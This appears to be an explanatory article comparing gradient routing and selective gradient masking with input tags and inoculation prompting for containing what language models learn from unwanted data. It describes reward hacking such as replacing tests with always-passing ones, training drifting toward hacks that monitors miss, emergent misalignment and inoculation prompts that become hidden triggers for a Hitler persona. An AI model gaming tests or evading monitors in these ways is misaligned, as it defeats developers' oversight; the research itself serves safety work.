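# Gradient routing and selective gradient masking compared with input tags as ways to contain what a model learns

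## The problem of training on data that teaches something unwanted

Gradient routing and input tags are two methods for limiting what a neural network retains from training data that teaches something its developer does not want. An input tag is a short piece of text that the developer adds to such data so that the network learns to show the unwanted behaviour only when the tag is present. Gradient routing restricts which of the network's parameters the data can change, without altering the text, and the developer deletes those parameters after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Either method can be useful because developers can usually identify only part of the troublesome data, and that data often teaches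 useful things as well.

### How an example changes a network

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the forward pass, each layer of the network combines its input with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is a single number that measures how bad that prediction was. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

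Backpropagation then works from the loss back towards the input. For each parameter it follows every path by which that parameter affected the loss, multiplies the rates of change along each path, and adds up the paths. The result is the parameter's gradient, ∂L/∂w, which measures how much the loss L would rise if the weight w rose slightly. The optimiser moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction:

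w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text, repeats this step over billions of tokens.

Suppose a person or a program has labelled an example as teaching something unwanted. The update rule does not use the label, because the loss depends only on the tokens and the weights. The gradient still reaches every weight that contributed to the prediction.

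For example, suppose a toy network with two weights, a and b, computes y = (a + b)x. Both weights start at zero, the input x is 1, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is ½(y − 1)². The gradient is −1 for each weight, so both rise equally until they reach 0.5. The network now gives the correct answer, with each weight contributing half. Labelling the example "dangerous" would not have changed this. Deleting b afterwards reduces y only to 0.5, and a little more training restores the correct answer. If the developer had instead held a's gradient at zero, b would have risen to 1 alone, and deleting it would have returned y to 0.

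Real networks have billions of weights, most of which serve many purposes. Ordinary training supervises only the networks' inputs and outputs, "without regard for their internal mechanisms", as Cloud and colleagues put it.

### What developers want to keep out

Researchers use "forget data" for examples that teach something unwanted and "retain data" for examples that teach what they want the model to keep. The terms describe what an example teaches, so a hazardous document that every check misses is still forget data, even though it is unlabelled.

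Training a model on everything and then removing the unwanted part of what it learned, which researchers call unlearning, has a poor record. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites a series of studies in which a few steps of further training on harmful text undid the unlearning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) likewise describes unlearning after pretraining as quick to reverse, and removing the text beforehand as more resistant. This has led to interest in methods that act while the model is still learning, which require labels.

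Labelling a pretraining corpus accurately is expensive. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic looked for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in such a corpus. The team had no labelled examples, so it had language models write harmful and harmless documents, and used these to compare six kinds of classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories). The most accurate was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written set of rules to apply. Running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned the corpus with a much smaller model that scored slightly lower on the test documents. The test scores were also an unreliable guide to how well the filter would work. When the team combined the two models in a two-step filter, a language model trained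 on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents differed too much from real ones.

Labelling errors are harder to deal with in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts at a task and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward in a way the developer did not intend, for example by replacing the test that checks a program with one that always passes. A developer can use a monitor, such as a keyword detector or a second language model, to flag these attempts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that monitors make systematic errors, so a given monitor misses some kinds of hack every time. Penalising the flagged attempts then moves training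 towards the undetected kinds, which still earn a high reward. If the developer discards the flagged attempts instead, the undetected ones stay in training and keep their reward.

Data that teaches something unwanted can also teach something useful. A paper on a pathogen also teaches statistics, technical English and ordinary biology, and a coding attempt that ends in a hack may contain competent programming up to that point. Whether a passage is unwanted can also depend on who will use the model. When Anthropic presented a method called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), it gave the example of advanced virology, which should be available to a vetted biosecurity laboratory but not to other users. Training a separately filtered frontier model for each audience would be too expensive.

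### Filtering and its price

Data filtering is the simple alternative to both tags and routing. The developer runs a classifier over the corpus, deletes what it flags, and trains on the rest. The training algorithm is unchanged, and a model cannot store a document it was never trained on. The difficulty is deciding which documents to remove.

A classifier's precision is the share of the documents it flags that belong in the unwanted category, and its recall is the share of all unwanted documents that it flags. To show the drawbacks of filtering, Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology classifier with 44% precision at 98% recall, which led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. The figures come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), where they describe a keyword blocklist, which is cruder than a trained classifier.

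O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology relevant to weapons, and ended with a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They flagged any document containing two or more of them. On a test mixture that included ordinary web documents, the blocklist caught 98.21% of the target documents, but only 44.02% of the documents it flagged belonged to the target category. The team also trained a classifier to recover documents flagged by mistake. For the pretraining stage of its two main filtered models, though, it used only the blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents.

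More than half of what the blocklist flagged in that test was harmless, a precision of 44%. Precision depends on the mix of documents, and it was 58% on a narrower test without the web documents. In a general corpus, where weapons-related biology is rare, it could well fall below 44%. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter because they preferred losing harmless text to letting harmful text through. They saw no loss of unrelated ability on standard tests, but they warn that removing so much data may affect a model in ways that benchmarks don't measure.

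A developer who wants to lose less useful data can raise the threshold at which the classifier flags a document, but some forget data will then get through. It is hard to predict how much harm that data will do. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of mislabelled text could be enough to teach them the unwanted material. Rathi and Radford cite an early example: GPT-2, a 2019 language model, acquired basic French from short French phrases scattered through English documents. They conclude that filtering is highly sensitive to labelling errors, though they also find that a poor classifier with a low threshold can still make an effective filter, given enough pretraining.

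They propose filtering tokens instead of whole documents. Training either ignores the loss on the forget tokens while leaving them visible as context, or replaces them with a placeholder. This keeps the harmless rest of a document but requires a label for every token.

### Knowledge and dispositions

The examples so far include both knowledge and dispositions. Knowledge is what a model can state or use, such as how a virus replicates, and a disposition is what a model tends to do, such as cheating on a test or going along with a harmful request. There is reason to think that a method that removes knowledge may fail to remove a disposition.

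O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data left their models with a lasting ignorance of weapons-related biology. Earlier teams had filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining data, but even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that precise facts come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a propensity such as toxicity can appear without precise facts.

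Rathi and Radford offer a compatible explanation from their experiments on medical knowledge. A model that has seen no medical text can still learn to refuse medical questions, because it only has to distinguish unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. It can't recognize toxic sentences this way, because they consist of ordinary words it has seen in harmless settings. Neither explanation is proven, but both give the same reason why filtering should work better on facts than on tendencies.

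Dangerous knowledge and unwanted dispositions also have different standards of success. Dangerous knowledge remains a hazard as long as it is in the weights, because a determined user may find a way to extract it. With a disposition, the developer mostly cares about what the model does by default, so a model that cheats only on request may be acceptable. Hiding something behind a condition is therefore a much weaker safeguard for virology than for reward hacking.

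It is also less obvious which data teaches a disposition. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025), a co-author of the gradient routing paper, suggested that ordinary discussion of AI might teach an unwanted one. If the training text describes AI systems as deceptive, the model may come to behave that way when it acts as an AI assistant.

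Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on models of 6.9 billion parameters, which had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in written scenarios. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% with most text about AI removed, 51% with synthetic documents about misbehaving AI added, and 9% with documents about well-behaved AI added. The rise to 51% did not appear on questions from sources that the synthetic documents had not covered, and it disappeared after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

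A March 2026 follow-up from OpenAI, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, found less evidence that such effects extend far. Researchers fine-tuned a model about the size of o4-mini on the same two kinds of document, then trained it in reasoning. The expected differences appeared on questions close to the documents. In more realistic tests, where the model worked as an agent, the researchers could not distinguish its results from those of a model without the extra documents. So documents can shape a model's dispositions, but the good evidence for this comes from situations that resemble the documents.

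### Two uses for an imperfect label

Filtering uses a label to decide whether an example enters training. A label can also affect how a model learns from an example that stays in the training data. Readers discussing TurnTrout's essay suggested testing two such methods, conditional pretraining and gradient routing, on a model trained on pessimistic writing about AI.

In conditional pretraining, the developer puts a tag in front of the labelled examples, trains in the usual way, and leaves the tag out (or sets a tag for good behaviour) when people use the model. Inoculation prompting is similar. The developer adds a prompt requesting the unwanted behaviour during training and removes it at deployment. A tag changes the forward pass and therefore the gradients, but training can still update every parameter. Developers hope the network will learn to behave badly only when the tag is present.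 Tagging takes few extra resources and no changes to the training code. Chen and colleagues object that the model still acquires the harmful knowledge, which a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a safeguard) might bring out.

Gradient routing, proposed by Cloud and colleagues in October 2024, controls which parameters each training example can change. It multiplies the gradients in the backward pass by factors that depend on the example. A factor of one everywhere gives ordinary backpropagation, while a factor of zero stops an example from changing a given part of the network. Labelled forget data can then change only a reserved set of weights, the forget parameters, while the remaining weights are the retain parameters. In the toy network, this is the case where a stays fixed and b does all the learning. Ablation, which sets the forget parameters to zero after training, is meant to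 remove the unwanted learning. One training run can also yield two models, one with the dangerous capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) singles this out as an advantage over filtering.

A developer whose labels are good enough to route the forget data could more easily use them to delete it. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing is still useful because labels are seldom complete, and unlabelled forget data tends to strengthen what the forget parameters already hold, an effect they call absorption. If absorption is weak, the retain parameters will learn the unwanted material from unlabelled forget data much as they would under filtering, and ablating the forget parameters will not remove it.

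## How an input tag gates behaviour, and how the gate leaks

Training with an input tag can still change every parameter, so containment depends on what the network learns about the tag. If the network ties the unwanted behaviour only partly to the tag, some of that behaviour still appears in ordinary use without the tag, which is called leakage. The amount of leakage depends on the kind of tag and the rest of the training data, and ordinary tests can miss it.

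### Conditional training

Conditional training uses arbitrary marker tokens as tags. The developer scores each piece of training text with a classifier, then puts a token meaning "good" in front of the pieces that pass a threshold and a token meaning "bad" in front of the rest. The model trains on all the text, and at deployment the developer puts the good token in front of each prompt.

The tokens mean nothing to the network at first. They acquire a meaning because they help with prediction. If insults are common after the bad token and rare after the good one, a network that takes account of the token has a lower loss than one that ignores it. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the overall mixture of text:

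p(x) = p(good) · p(x | good) + p(bad) · p(x | bad)

Conditional training teaches the model p(x | good) and p(x | bad) separately, and deployment uses only p(x | good). The model can still learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from the bad text, which a filter would have removed.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining, filtering, and three other ways of using the classifier's scores. They trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. The unwanted text was offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that broke the language's style guide. An automatic scorer judged each sentence of prose and each line of code. Tagging at this level worked much better than giving each document a single tag. Leaving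 1% of sentences untagged slightly improved general ability. When the models wrote prose, the team set the probability of both tag tokens to zero so that a model could not produce the bad token partway through.

The score for offensive language was the classifier's estimate of the probability that a passage was toxic. Samples from the ordinary model averaged 0.0141 and samples from the conditional model 0.0011. Filtering came closest to matching the conditional models and did better on code style, but on both code style and personal information it reduced the models' general ability more than any other method did. The conditional models did about as well as the ordinary ones on tests of language understanding, but worse at writing working code. These figures are weaker because the same scorer labelled the training data and rated the samples. If it failed to recognise some kind of offensive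 text, that text would have gone into training with a good token and would not have raised the model's score when it appeared in the samples.

The tags worked better when they were introduced earlier. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model that had tags throughout pretraining scored 0.0013. The best model that trained normally on the first half of the data and used the scorer's feedback only on the second half scored 0.0018.

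Korbak and colleagues also had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts designed to draw out the unwanted text over ten rounds, each building on the most successful prompts so far. The conditional and filtered models generally held up best, and on offensive language and personal information the conditional models' scores stayed up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models. But the scores kept rising through all ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off. The good token therefore made unwanted text rare by default, but a persistent adversary could still draw out more of it.

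A tag can also serve as a built-in detector. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and inserted a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of the text's length. Safe passages never contained it. The developer sets no tag at deployment. As the model writes, a search procedure checks how likely the warning token is to come next after each candidate continuation. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probability and picks the most likely text from the rest. This protection applies only where the developer controls how the model generates text.

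The main result was a fall in the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with, from 38.8% to 8.4%, but the tag accounts for only part of it. Rewriting the mildly unsafe text in an educational style brought the rate down to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and adding moral education texts brought it to 20.0%. The tag and the search procedure appear to account for the remaining fall of about 12 points. Maini and colleagues measured most of these rates after further training on mathematics problems, because such harmless training often weakens a model's safety training.

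They also compared a model that saw the tag during pretraining with one that had standard pretraining and saw the tag only in later fine-tuning (a short stage of further training on a smaller dataset). The rate was about 8% for the first and about 30% for the second, and they conclude that the tag has to be present from the start. But the 8% figure is for the complete package, so the rewritten data may explain part of the difference. Korbak and colleagues' comparison is cleaner and supports the same conclusion.

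### Why a tag takes only part of the behaviour

A toy network with two weights, b and g, shows where leakage comes from. The weight b contributes to a behaviour whether or not the tag is present, and g contributes only when it is. The output y is b + g·s on a tagged example, where s is the strength of the tag's signal, and b on an untagged one. Every training example is tagged and shows the unwanted behaviour, so its target is 1. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is ½(y − 1)².

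The gradient is (y − 1) for b and s·(y − 1) for g. At every step, then, g moves s times as far as b, and g = s·b throughout training. Training stops when the output reaches 1, which means b + s²·b = 1, and therefore

b = 1/(1 + s²)

At deployment the developer leaves out the tag, so the output is b. With s = 1, half of the behaviour leaks, and with s = 3, a tenth leaks. A stronger signal makes a larger share of the behaviour depend on the tag, but no finite strength makes all of it do so, because training on the tagged examples does not penalize raising b.

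Suppose the developer adds untagged examples of the same inputs with a target of 0. Only b = 0 and g = 1/s fit both kinds of example. Training reaches this result whatever the strength of the tag, if it runs long enough. A tag controls a behaviour completely when the training data also includes the same situations without the tag or the behaviour.

Korbak and colleagues' design provides this contrast, since good and bad sentences often appear side by side in the same document. This may partly explain why tagging sentences worked better than tagging documents, although tagging sentences is also more precise. Labelling errors weaken the contrast. If a tenth of the untagged examples in the toy case are forget data that the classifier missed, b settles at 0.1, and a stronger tag does not help.

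### Inoculation prompting

Unlike an arbitrary control token, an inoculation prompt describes the unwanted behaviour in plain language, so the model can understand it before training starts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used this method on reward hacking. Their fine-tuning data contained programs that passed the given tests without solving the problem, and they changed the prompts to request code that would work only on those tests. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the useful skills.

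A separate 2025 paper by Tan and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, shows in a toy setting that the effect can be selective. Every answer in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was present during training, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

The toy network also shows why the tag's wording matters. Suppose s = 1 and the model already largely follows the instruction, so that g starts at 0.8 instead of 0. Training then has to raise the tagged output by only 0.2. The two weights share this equally, so b ends at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an arbitrary token of the same strength. If the instruction already produces the behaviour in full, there is no error and neither weight changes. Wichers and colleagues found the same pattern in real models,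 where prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training worked better as inoculations. They suggest choosing prompts on this basis.

A prompt can also make the model behave worse than the training data does. In a discussion of the *Inoculation prompting* work, a member of the project wrote that the original idea was to make the instructions agree with the behaviour that training reinforces, so that the model would still be learning to follow instructions. The commenter had come to think that the prompt works through this overshoot, which keeps training from strengthening the misbehaving character. In the toy network, g then starts at 1.2. Training lowers both weights, and b ends at −0.1, so the model is less inclined to the behaviour than it was at the start.

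The method relies on what the model can already do when asked, so it has limits that an arbitrary token does not. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that when he and his co-authors fine-tuned models on fixed examples, prompts quite specific to the expected hack worked best. Writing such prompts requires the developer to know in advance how the model will cheat. But Anthropic found that general prompts worked well in reinforcement learning.

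Removing an unwanted behaviour may also not be enough. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims. A good answer has to reject the claim and give the correct one. On greatest common divisor problems, inoculated models rarely did both.

### Gating that nobody intended

Fixed text in the training data can act as a tag even if it has nothing to do with the behaviour. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed, arbitrary prompt during fine-tuning can keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. They call this conditionalization. In the toy network, this is the case where g starts at zero. The prompt is uninformative, but because it is always present, part of whatever the network learns comes to depend on it.

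This affects wanted traits too. When a developer uses an inoculation prompt to suppress cheating, some of the coding skill from the same examples may also become tied to the prompt. Riché and Warncke found that varying the prompt's wording during training sometimes brought the wanted traits back, but often weakened the suppression of the unwanted ones. The size of the effect depended heavily on the set-up, and they could not say how much of inoculation prompting's success it explains.

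Gating does not explain all of the protection that inoculation prompts give. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compares these prompts, which ask for the unwanted trait, with placebo prompts that do not, on three models of 6.9 billion parameters. The trait was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Without inoculation, 6.6 to 7.3% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2 to 0.3% after training with a strong inoculation prompt. The inoculation prompts worked better than the placebos, and part of the protection remained even when the prompt was present at test time. If the prompt had only gated the behaviour, the misalignment would have returned with it, so in these models at least, inoculation also reduced what they learned.

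Joseph Bejjani (2026) found the reverse when he fine-tuned a model of about one billion parameters on risky financial advice. The training prompts that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use also brought it out most strongly when he used them again at test time.

### Cues that open the gate

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used emergent misalignment to study how far a gated behaviour can spread to prompts that merely resemble the training data. In the standard test for emergent misalignment, the model answers eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world, and another language model judges the answers. GPT-4o fine-tuned only on programs with hidden security flaws gives some misaligned answers, though the questions have nothing to do with code.

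A common remedy is to dilute the bad data with good. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in varying proportions. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time for every mixture, even with 90% insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) telling the model to give its answer as a Python string in a harmless template. With 20% insecure code in training, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from another company, showed the same pattern.

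The code-like format acted as a tag in this data, although nobody had added one. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies that depend on context. These correspond to b and g in the toy network. The ordinary conversations act like the untagged examples with a target of 0, so they push b down and leave g in place. Conditional training aims for the same result, but here the developer neither chose the cue nor knows what it is.

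Another experiment used 6,000 cooking recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained poison. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the question about quick money mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of answers were misaligned, and when the user claimed to be bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. The subject of fish was enough to bring out general misbehaviour unrelated to food or poison. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to the standard questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

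Training on good data after the bad data worked better than mixing the two. After GPT-4o was trained on the insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, its misalignment rate was close to zero on standard questions and 0.41% under the coding prompt, about ten times as high. Most of the misalignment came from two of the eight questions.

### When the inoculation prompt is the cue

Dubiński and colleagues then applied inoculation prompting to the insecure code, putting the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. On the standard questions with no system prompt, this reduced emergent misalignment, as Tan and colleagues had found. But the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers again under harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and did so especially often under one that encouraged it to be politically incorrect.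 The highest rate under any system prompt tested was 31%. The harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version fine-tuned on secure code, so the inoculated training caused it. Because every training example had a system prompt, the network may have tied the behaviour to the presence of a system prompt that describes the assistant, as well as to the particular words.

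Another test hid a persona in a dataset by mixing 90 questions whose answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on the data took on the persona only when that instruction was present. Without inoculation, the models responded to the instruction by giving their name as Hitler 31% of the time. To inoculate the models, Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler when the system prompt was absent, and the researchers left the tenth out of the analysis.

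When the inoculation prompt was put back, the models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. In models trained without it, the same prompt brought the rate to zero. Inoculation had therefore created a new and stronger trigger. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, brought out the persona at substantial rates. So did "When roleplaying, be funny!", though the rate ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others. That last result is weaker evidence against inoculation than it looks, because the prompt also raised the rate to 69% in models with no inoculation.

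Inoculation had a smaller effect on general misalignment. On the standard questions, again with the formatting instruction, it lowered the share of misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but the share was 13% when the inoculation prompt was present at test time.

The wording of the prompt also determined how easily other prompts could trigger the behaviour. Another inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have, removed the persona entirely in normal use. The exact prompt brought the persona back 90% of the time, and some close paraphrases also worked. The same prompt without the words "20th-century" or "well-known" did not. Dubiński and colleagues regard the two cases as examples of the range of possible outcomes and don't claim a general rule.

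A prompt that gives an innocent reason for the bad behaviour leaks in a similar way. In one dataset, users asked for insecure code and explained that they needed it for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions had a classroom framing like the one in training, 7.1% of answers were misaligned on average. For GPT-4o models trained on the same data, the figure was only 0.3%.

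### Training on the model's own answers

In all of these experiments, the models learned off-policy, from answers they had not written themselves. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own attempts. If the model writes its answers with the inoculation prompt in place, the prompt already accounts for most of their content, so training should have less to change. In the toy network, the tagged output starts close to the target.

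Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt told the model to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia and be truthful about everything else. Before training, this prompt caused practically no misalignment on the standard questions. GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B each wrote answers under the prompt, and the team then trained each model on either its own answers or the other's. A model learns almost nothing from training on a faithful sample of its own output, so they kept only answers in which no word began with the letter "a". A second version used a stricter rule that made the two models' answers differ more. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the standard questions when the exact training prompt was present.

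| Model | Trained on the other model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | about 12% | about 12% |
| Qwen3-32B, stricter rule | 11.5% | 2.3% |

For GPT-4.1, training on its own answers also removed the misalignment that had appeared under similar and opposite prompts. But the exact training prompt still produced misalignment in every on-policy case. That prompt had been harmless before training, so the model learned something beyond trivia even from its own lies. For Qwen3-32B, on-policy data helped only when the alternative data was very unlike the model's own output.

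Including reasoning text in the training data also reduces misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers written by Qwen3-32B. When Qwen had written the answers without reasoning first, 18.4% of DeepSeek's answers were misaligned under the exact training prompt. When Qwen had reasoned first and the training data included that reasoning, the figure was 3.1%. The team's explanation is that the reasoning works as a longer inoculation, because it spells out an innocent motive, such as the user having asked for a wrong answer. However, most of the drop remained when the team removed the reasoning text and kept only the final answers and the empty reasoning markers, which gave a rate of 6.3%.

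These results help to explain why inoculation prompting has worked well in practice. In a 2025 paper cited by Dubiński and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning, where models had become misaligned by learning to hack their rewards. Anthropic has since begun to use the technique in training its Claude models. In the 2025 study, training was on-policy and the models reasoned before answering, both of which reduced leakage in the trivia experiments. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried an off-policy version, in which they rewrote the prompts of finished attempts to permit hacking and then fine-tuned on the result. Misalignment remained after this training, particularly in tests where the model acted as an agent.

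Dubiński and colleagues offer a further, more speculative reason. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that inoculation breaks a link, formed in pretraining, between a bad act and a generally bad character. This link may be weaker for cheating on a test than for a Nazi persona or deliberately insecure code, and so easier to break.

MacDiarmid and colleagues evaluated their models without the training prompt, so the reduction of 75 to 90% describes ordinary use and does not rule out a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues looked for triggers, but only in small supervised fine-tuning runs, and they leave the same search under full reinforcement learning to future work. They also had full knowledge of the training data, whereas a developer who does not know which bad examples slipped in would have little idea which prompts to try.

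## How gradient masking confines learning to chosen parameters

With gradient masking, unlike with an input tag, the developer decides before training which weights an example may change. Masking contains the unwanted learning only if the forget data doesn't change the retain parameters and the retain parameters still work after the developer deletes the forget parameters.

### Weights on the backward pass

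Cloud and colleagues define gradient routing on the network's computational graph. Each node in this graph is a quantity that the network computes, and an edge runs from each quantity to every quantity computed directly from it, which is called its child. The final node is the loss L. Backpropagation finds the effect of a node v on the loss from the effects of its children. Gradient routing multiplies the contribution along each edge by a factor α, which can differ from one training example to the next. For an example zᵢ the rule becomes

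∂̃L(zᵢ)/∂̃v = Σᵤ αᵢ(v,u) · ∂̃L(zᵢ)/∂̃u · ∂u(zᵢ)/∂v

where the sum runs over the children u of v, and the tilde marks a derivative that routing has altered. The calculation starts at the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. The full set of factors for one example is its gradient route.

A factor of 1 on an edge leaves backpropagation unchanged, and a factor of 0 cuts the edge. A factor between 0 and 1 weakens the update, and a negative factor pushes the weights away from predicting the example. The forward pass stays the same, so the network makes the same prediction whatever the route, and any standard optimiser can use the altered gradients. Backpropagation computes each derivative from those later in the network, so cutting an edge also removes that path from the gradients of everything earlier.

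Nobody sets billions of factors by hand. Cloud and colleagues mask the outputs of a few layers, mostly with zeros and ones, and use the same mask for all data of one kind. The code takes a few lines:

```
for layer, mask in zip(layers, masks):
    out = layer(x)
    x = mask * out + (1 - mask) * stop_gradient(out)
```

`stop_gradient` returns its input unchanged in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats the result as a constant. The new x therefore equals `out`, and its derivative with respect to `out` equals the mask, so the gradient passes where the mask is 1 and stops where it is 0.

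Routing controls which examples change a weight, but the weight may still be useful for other examples. Cloud and colleagues found this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from the list. They wanted one half of the list to encode handwritten digits 0 to 4 and the other half to encode 5 to 9. With routing and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards zero, a decoder that used only the second half reconstructed 5 to 9 with an average error of 0.08 and 0 to 4 with an error of 0.32. But when they trained an encoder on 5 to 9 alone, without the penalty, it learned enough to encode the other digits too, and both groups could be reconstructed from its encodings with an error of 0.08. Data filtering has the same limit, since a model trained only on ordinary biology may still be able to work out some virology.

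### Expand, Route, Ablate

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer moves information between positions in the text through several parallel heads, and the MLP processes each position through a row of hidden units, or neurons. Each layer adds its result to a running vector that passes from block to block.

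Cloud and colleagues applied routing to a transformer of 28 million parameters that learned from simple children's stories. Their forget data was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They called their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. **Expand.** Add randomly initialised neurons to chosen layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch on all the stories, with old and new neurons taking part in every prediction. On selected tokens in the forget stories, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in the chosen layers, to zero or even below it, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
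3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune the model for a very small number of steps on retain stories to repair the damage.

A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing barely changed when the team deleted those neurons, so routing caused the loss of the forest stories.

The repair step is needed because ordinary tokens pass through the whole network and update all of it, so their predictions can come to depend on the neurons that the developer will delete. The problem was severe in a larger trial, in which Cloud and colleagues used a model of 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "influenza", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A short round of fine-tuning on web text then repaired nearly all the damage on ordinary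 text but less of the damage on biology text.

Cloud and colleagues also worried about what they call an "internal tug of war". Each training token raises the probability of the word that came next and lowers the probability of all the others. If the original neurons learn from everything except the routed words, they may learn to give those words very low probabilities, while the new neurons push the probabilities back up. Deleting the new neurons would then raise the loss on forget data without removing any knowledge of the topic. Preliminary measurements suggested that this was not happening. Compared with a model that had never trained on forget data, the routed model had a higher loss on forget tokens that the team had not routed and a lower loss on those it had routed, the opposite of what a tug of war would produce.

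### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the variant from Shilov and colleagues, masks every block instead of a few chosen layers. It also trains the network on some general text with the forget parameters switched off, so that it learns to work without them.

The method reserves some attention heads and some MLP hidden units in each block. In their main test of labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated the Spanish as forget data. They reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units in each block. An MLP computes

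h = σ(x·W₁ + b₁), o = h·W₂ + b₂

where x is the input, h holds the activations of the hidden units, σ is a simple nonlinear function and o is the output. A forget unit owns the column of W₁ that feeds it, its entry in b₁ and the row of W₂ that carries its activation out. A forget head likewise owns the matrices that compute its queries, keys and values, and its rows of the attention layer's output matrix. The output biases belong to the retain parameters because all units share them. With the dimensions of the bilingual model, this comes to about 98,000 forget weights per block, or 1.2 million in the whole model, which is just under 2% of its parameters.

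Word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, normally count as retain parameters. In the bilingual test, however, Shilov and colleagues let both languages update the embeddings, because Spanish has many tokens that English lacks.

Each training example follows one of three rules, depending on its label.

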